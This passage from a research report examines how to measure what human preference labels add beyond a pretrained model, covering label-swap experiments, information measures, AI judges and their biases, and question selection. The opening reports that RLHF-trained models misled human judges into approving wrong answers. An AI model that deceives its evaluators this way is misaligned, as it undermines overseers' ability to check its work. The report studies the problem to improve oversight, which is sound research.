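Paying judges for accuracy may not be enough. Wen, Zhong and colleagues paid their question judges $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, but the judges still approved most of the wrong answers after RLHF. Removing time limits may not be enough either, since the people whose ratings trained the task-specific reward model had none. The correct answers, however, came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, and models trained directly on correctness improved at the task and misled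 the judges far less often. Combining several careful judgments may therefore help more than offering one hurried judge a bonus.

The GPT-4o episode is some evidence that expertise helps, because a few expert testers noticed a problem that users' ratings had not revealed. The evidence for AI assistance is weaker. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tuned four methods, one of which trained the strong model to write critiques that would help its weak teacher judge answers. None of the four recovered more than 23% of the gap on chat preferences. But the teacher was a very small language model, and a person might make better use of a critique.

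People could also label only the cases they can judge reliably and hope the model applies what it learns to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess by training models on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved overall, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

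## How can the information that only humans supply be measured?

Non-redundant human information is what human labels reveal about the desired behavior that the pretrained model and the task description can't predict. Wen and colleagues knew exactly what their model was missing because they had invented the reader, who loves poems about the sun. Nobody knows this about real raters, so researchers have to estimate it. They can swap one source of labels for another, measure how much labels improve predictions, work out how many human labels an AI judge can replace, or sort preferences into named features, though each method can mislead in a different way.

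### Swapping the labels

A label-swap experiment trains two copies of a model that differ only in who or what supplied the labels. To keep everything else the same, both sources have to label the same pairs of answers and supply the same number of labels. Both reward models have to start from the same pretrained model, since a reward model inherits some of its starting model's preferences. The two copies also need equally careful tuning, because a KL penalty that suits consistent labels may be too weak for noisy ones. The people who score the results should not be the ones who labeled the training data, but in AlpacaFarm they were.

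A careful experiment can end in a tie even when the labels contain different information. Suppose people are better at noticing factual errors and an AI judge is better at noticing confusing explanations. If evaluators care equally about both, the two assistants will get the same score after learning different things. A third copy trained on both sets of labels should beat the other two, but this depends on how researchers combine the labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses human labels to correct for the judge's bias and reports better results than simply mixing the two kinds of labels. Lee and colleagues, who trained on the two kinds together, saw no benefit.

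A tie can also mean that the test was too small. If people prefer one assistant 52% of the time, it takes about 2,500 comparisons for that lead to reach two standard errors. Training a copy of the model on random labels also helps, because it shows how much of the improvement comes from the format of the examples. In some of Shrivastava and colleagues' tests, the format accounted for most of the improvement.

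### Measuring how much labels improve predictions

Researchers can also skip the finished assistants and measure how much human labels help a model predict human choices. They set aside some comparisons for testing and have the pretrained model read the task description and give each possible choice a probability. They then train a predictor on other human labels, with the pretrained model's probability as one of its inputs, and test it on the same comparisons. The average improvement in bits is

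drop in log loss = average of log₂(p_after / p_before)

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the pretrained model and the trained predictor gave to the answer the rater chose.

Suppose the pretrained model gives reply A a 60% chance of being chosen and the trained predictor gives it 75%. If the rater picks A, the improvement is log₂(0.75/0.60), or 0.32 bits. If the rater picks B, it is log₂(0.25/0.40), or −0.68 bits. If raters pick A in 75% of such cases, the average improvement is 0.07 bits. With 2,000 test comparisons like this one, the standard error would be about 0.01 bits.

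The pretrained model has to be calibrated before the comparison. If it is overconfident, a few labels can reduce its log loss just by making its probabilities less extreme, without teaching it anything about what people prefer.

The trained predictor should also be given the pretrained model's probabilities. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measured how much grammatical information each layer of a network contains beyond the words themselves. Subtracting a baseline's score from a layer's score penalizes the layer for lacking information the baseline has, even if the layer adds something new. They therefore compared a predictor that used only the baseline with one that used both the baseline and the layer. For ELMo, an early language model, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for one layer and 0.16 for the next. The combined method gave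 0.22 and 0.20, so the drop between layers was smaller than with subtraction. Similarly, a reward model trained on a few thousand labels could predict worse than the pretrained model overall and still have learned something the pretrained model lacks.

Hewitt and colleagues' method estimates a form of usable information, or V-information. V is a set of allowed predictors, such as every version of a network that training could produce. Let H_V(Y | B) be the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach when it is given B. Then

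I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X)

Here Y is the rater's choice, B is the pretrained model's prediction, and X is the request with its two answers. The pretrained model already received X as input, so the text isn't new. The predictor learns from the human labels to use something in the text that the pretrained model did not use or weighted differently.

Unlike ordinary mutual information, V-information takes computing ability into account. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) points out that decrypting the message creates usable information, so the data processing inequality doesn't hold for V-information. A reward model can likewise make the information in a set of comparisons more usable without adding to it.

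The result therefore depends on which predictor researchers use. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) used T5-base, a small language model, to measure the information in several preference datasets. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the difference in length between two answers gave 0.037 bits per comparison, and the rest of the text added 0.079, for a total of about 0.12. Lee and colleagues' reward model for helpful dialogue, built on PaLM 2, predicted human choices with 76% accuracy, which is equivalent to at least 0.20 bits per comparison if the model was calibrated. The human labels presumably contained more information than T5-base could extract.

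On a dataset of Reddit comments, where users' votes decided which of two comments was better, T5-base extracted 0.117 bits from the text. Length alone gave 0.066 bits, more than half as much. Both figures are relative to a predictor that sees no text, so they don't measure non-redundant information. A pretrained model could probably guess that people often prefer longer answers, and whatever it guessed correctly would not count as non-redundant.

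Zhang, Behzad and colleagues also scored individual comparisons by how much the text helped T5-base predict the choice. They removed about 8,000 of the 43,000 harmlessness comparisons because the text made the prediction worse. A model trained on the rest gave higher probability to the preferred answer 64.6% of the time, compared with 60.4% for a model trained on all of them. Removing comparisons at random made almost no difference. This filtering probably removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove unusual judgments that only people could have supplied.

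### How many bits people had to supply

The drop in log loss measures how much labels improve each prediction, but not how much information people had to supply, since a single bit can improve thousands of predictions.

Minimum description length accounts for both. It measures the length of the shortest description of the labels, in two parts:

total length = bits to describe the predictor + bits to describe the labels, given the predictor

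In the worked example from the start of the report, the pretrained model's uncertainty was 0.81 bits per comparison and the rater's noise was 0.61 bits. Describing 10,000 labels would therefore take 8,100 bits with the pretrained model and 6,100 with a perfect predictor. If it takes 500 bits to describe what the perfect predictor learned, the total is 6,600, which is 1,500 fewer than with the pretrained model alone. If it takes 3,000 bits, the total is 9,100, which is 1,000 more.

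Researchers can avoid describing the predictor by having it predict each label before training on it. They plot its log loss against the number of labels it has seen. For an ideal learner, the area between this curve and the noise limit equals the information the labels have revealed about the rater's standards. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 0.81 bits to the noise limit of 0.61 bits over the first 1,000 labels and then stays there. The area is 100 bits, no matter how many more labels people provide. The earlier upper bound for 100,000 labels was 20,000 bits, so in this case nearly all of those bits would repeat information from earlier labels.

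A real model learns more slowly than an ideal one, which makes the area too large. If its loss never reaches the noise limit, the area keeps growing with each new label, even if the model has stopped learning.

### Estimating the limit set by noise

The best way to estimate the noise limit is to have people judge some pairs twice, a few weeks apart and with the answers in the opposite order. If a rater strays from their own standards with probability e each time, independently, the two choices will match with probability

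a = (1 − e)² + e²

which gives e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2. If the choices match 74.5% of the time, e is 15% and the noise limit is 0.61 bits.

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally difficult. Suppose half the pairs have an obvious winner and the other half are so close that raters choose at random. Repeated choices would match 75% of the time, and the formula would give a noise limit of 0.60 bits, but the correct figure is 0.50. Researchers would underestimate how much there is to learn. Grouping pairs by difficulty and using the formula within each group reduces this error.

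*Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates noise without repeating questions. It shows users answers from two different models, estimates from their choices how attentive each user is, and trains only on the attentive users' labels. However, a careful user with unusual tastes might look inattentive.

### How many human labels a judge can replace

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of an assistant's answers people would approve. People score a small random sample, and an AI judge scores those answers and a very large number of others. A standard way to combine the scores, called prediction-powered inference, is

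estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the sample)

The term in parentheses shows whether the sample was easier or harder than usual, based on the judge's scores. λ sets how much weight those scores get. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge scores too high, because the same error appears in both of the judge's averages and cancels.

Let r be the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. With unlimited judge labels and the best λ, the correction removes a fraction r² of the variance, so each human label is worth 1/(1 − r²) human labels used without the correction. The last column of the table gives the rate of agreement between the judge and people that corresponds to r, assuming that the two assistants being compared are equally popular and that the judge's errors favor neither.

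| Correlation r | Value of each human label | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 65% |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 80% |
| 0.71 | 2.00 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 95% |

If the judge's labels correlate with human labels at r = 0.6, adding the judge makes an estimate from 1,000 human labels as precise as one from about 1,560 human labels alone. Collecting more judge labels can't improve on this, because the remaining error comes from the human sample.

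In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that no unbiased method can do better when every answer is scored as right or wrong. They also showed that r² can't exceed 1/2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates but is right at least half the time. Correction with such a judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

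The proof describes the situation with three numbers: how often the model's answers are right (b), how often the judge's verdict is correct, and the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. If the first two are fixed, r² is highest when the judge rejects either none of the wrong answers or all of them. When it rejects none, r² never exceeds 1/9. When it rejects all of them, its only mistakes are rejections of right answers. In that case r² either stays at or below 1/4 or is highest when the judge is exactly as accurate as the model, which gives

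r² = 1 − 1/(2b)

This approaches 1/2 as b approaches 1.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. An equally accurate judge makes 10 mistakes. The most useful judge of this kind rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones, so only half its rejections are correct. Here r² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues' main tests used multiple-choice questions and experts' comparisons of chatbot replies. Judges that gave right-or-wrong verdicts more than doubled the value of human labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting judges give probabilities helped, but judges weaker than the model they evaluated still didn't exceed the twofold limit. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises to fourfold.

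A judge with a high rate of agreement can still be useless. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves everything will be correct 90% of the time and provide no information. Uncorrected scores can also reverse a ranking. Suppose several models correctly answer every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right, plus some that it gets wrong. The judge will mark those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model will get the lowest score. Random errors are less harmful. In one of Dorner and colleagues' experiments, a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made random mistakes preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

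The theorem is about evaluation, which estimates one model's average score. Training a reward model is a different problem, because the reward model has to learn which answers are better, not just how good they are on average. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, student models sometimes outperformed the models that labeled their training data, so a judge's labels may be more valuable for training than the theorem's limit suggests. The theorem also doesn't apply when judging answers is much easier than producing them.

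A low r doesn't necessarily mean that the judge lacks information about what people want, because rater noise also lowers r. If a rater strayed from their own standards 15% of the time, a judge that knew those standards perfectly would still disagree with the rater that often. In a comparison between equally popular assistants, r would then be 0.7, and each human label would be worth 1.96.

The theorem also does not cover methods that accept a small bias in exchange for a more precise estimate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) used human labels to estimate a plausible range for the judge's error rates, then restricted the calculation to that range. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to 30% compared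 with the best alternative. The method helped most when there were few human labels.

### When the judge's bias can be identified

Prediction-powered inference uses human scores to correct the judge. Some researchers try to do without them by estimating the bias from the judge's own comparisons, but Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that this can't work for biases such as a preference for long answers. In the usual model, the judge's choice depends on

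(quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B) + position bias

where c is the judge's preference for length. Suppose one adds 0.5 × length to the quality of every answer and subtracts 0.5 from c. Every predicted choice stays exactly the same. If a judge prefers the longer explanation of the moon landing, its comparisons can't show whether that explanation is better or the judge just likes length.

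This held for 48 sets of comparisons from real judges. All values of c fitted the data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. A "debiased" score therefore depends on an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. The correction helped when quality and length were only weakly related, but made the results worse once their correlation passed a threshold that varied from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup. Position bias is different, because researchers can measure it by swapping the order of the answers.

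Xu, Zeng and colleagues suggest two solutions. One is to collect a few trusted labels and check whether the correction brings the judge closer to them. In 6,000 decisions with at least ten such labels, this test never approved a correction it should have rejected. The other is to write the same content at two lengths and treat both versions as equally good, so that any consistent preference between them counts as bias. This second method makes c measurable, but someone still has to decide that the extra words add nothing of value, and an explanation that seems padded to an adult may be easier for a six-year-old to follow.

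Correction greatly improved the results of five of 15 AI judges, all cheaper models that favored elaborate answers, but made no difference for the most capable ones.

### Sorting preferences into named features

Researchers can study what kind of information a model is missing, which log loss and correlations don't show, by breaking preferences down into features that people can understand. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) gave GPT-4o 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, and asked it to explain each choice. It produced 4,469 different reasons. After the researchers grouped similar ones, 21 categories covered over 89% of them. The most common were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy.

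The researchers then asked 50 people why someone else might have made the recorded choices. They selected GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" in 8.35% of cases. The explanations were therefore plausible, but not necessarily correct. GPT-4o was given the winning answer and could probably have produced a reason for the opposite choice too. It also couldn't name a reason it didn't recognize, which is a serious limitation when the goal is to find what models miss. The 89% is a share of the reasons GPT-4o produced, not of the information in the human labels.

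Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found the features before asking a model to name them. They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder reduced each difference to a few features, typically about four out of 32. A language model described each feature from examples, and another model checked whether the description matched new examples. The researchers then measured how strongly each feature predicted people's choices, after accounting for answer length.

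The preferences a dataset can measure are distinct from those its raters express, and depend on how the paired answers differ. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the choices can't show whether people like formality. The answers in PRISM differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. The answers in Community Alignment were deliberately varied and differed more in content.

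The named features captured about two-thirds of the predictive signal that an ordinary reward model found. The rest may reflect qualities that the features missed or that are hard to describe. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in math and coding, because this method is unlikely to detect whether an answer is correct.

Feature names can be misleading too. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left, so a general dislike of environmentalism probably doesn't explain the drop. The examples suggest that the remarks were irrelevant to what users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability even when it is relevant.

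Neither study tests which of these preferences a pretrained model already predicts, but Movva and colleagues' final step could be extended to do so. Researchers could include the pretrained model's prediction alongside each feature:

log-odds of choosing A = constant + w × (model's predicted log-odds) + β × (difference in the feature) + γ × (difference in length)

If β is close to zero, the pretrained model already gives the feature about the right weight. If β is large, human labels contain information about the feature that the model lacks. Pairs with a large β would be good candidates for more human labels.

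Developers may not want to use every preference they find in human feedback. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. When Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 labels most affected by this preference against refusals, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, without a noticeable loss elsewhere.

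*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) summarizes a preference dataset as a short list of principles, which also gives a rough description length for the data. If a model can predict the choices almost as well from a few sentences as from the full dataset, people conveyed little more than those sentences. But a short list can miss important preferences. Movva and colleagues found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as this method did, including the preference against refusals.

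*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) divides a reward model into 20 parts that specialize in different kinds of request, such as requests for advice on a personal or professional problem. Measuring the drop in log loss for each kind of request would show where human labels help most.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Researchers can learn as much from a few well-chosen questions as from many random ones, so the number of labels that seem necessary depends on how they choose the questions. Houlsby and colleagues' rule picks the questions that should reveal the most about a person's standards, but these may take longer to answer, so time matters too. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to teach a program whether words are positive or negative. They measured how long real people took to answer, and used simulated people based on human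 ratings to see how many answers the program needed.

| Question | Most bits per answer | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

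Ranking needs the fewest answers, but picking one word takes slightly less time overall. Reading two long explanations takes much longer than reading one word, so the best format could be different for language models.

People can also give reasons for their choices. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, people say which example is better and which features mattered. If someone says they chose a mushroom for its color and shape, the method infers that they probably don't care about its weight. Such reasons could help distinguish a preference for long answers from a preference for the extra facts they contain.

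Tests of these methods should give each method the same number of labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) does this when it measures how well the resulting reward models pick the best of eight answers. But it uses two existing reward models to determine the best answer, and one of them, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, was trained partly on human annotation. The test may therefore favor questions that recover what earlier raters already taught that model.

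Choosing informative questions can also distort the measurement. If researchers ask only about cases where the pretrained model is unsure, the labels will seem more valuable per comparison than they are on ordinary requests, and the researchers may miss cases where the model is confidently wrong. They therefore need a separate random sample for testing, however they choose the training questions.

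### A design that controls for earlier human feedback and noise

Lee and colleagues' judge had already been trained to follow instructions, and Wen and colleagues' pretrained models may have been trained on published preference data. In a stricter experiment, researchers could take a pretrained model whose training text is public, remove known preference datasets and chatbot transcripts from that text, and train the model again. Retraining is expensive, but a small model would be enough for a first test.

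They would then write new requests and have the pretrained model produce several different answers to each, using a prompt instead of post-training. New raters would compare the answers, and a second group would supply the test labels. Each rater would judge about a tenth of the pairs again two weeks later, to give an estimate of noise. The researchers would train otherwise identical predictors and assistants on labels from several sources:

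| Source of training labels | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Random choice | How much comes from seeing the format |
| The pretrained model | How much the model can learn from its own judgments |
| A post-trained AI judge | What a more capable judge and its earlier human feedback add |
| New raters | What new human judgments add |
| New raters and the AI judge | Whether the two sources contain different information |
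| A hidden rule chosen by the researchers | Whether the method can detect missing information |

The hidden rule could be a preference for poems that contain a particular word chosen from 1,000 possibilities, which takes about 10 bits to specify, as in the earlier example. If the estimate from the learning curve is far from 10 bits, the method isn't reliable enough to measure real preferences. If the estimate is roughly 10 bits for the hidden rule and almost zero for the new raters, their labels were probably redundant for that model and task.

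The main result would be the drop in log loss on the second group's choices, compared with the largest drop that noise allows. The researchers should measure it with a few hundred labels and then with progressively more, up to at least 30,000, because Shrivastava and colleagues found that gold labels could keep helping well beyond 2,000. A third group of people would compare the finished assistants without knowing how each was trained. This comparison is necessary because labels that improve predictions don't always produce a better assistant, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

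Most researchers can't retrain a leading model or inspect all its pretraining text, but they can check for leaked labels by collecting new comparisons with the same instructions as an old public dataset. If the model predicts the old choices much better than the new ones, it may have seen the old labels, although the raters or the requests may also have changed. Leaked labels make new human labels look more redundant than they are, so a drop in log loss measured on such a model probably understates what people originally supplied.
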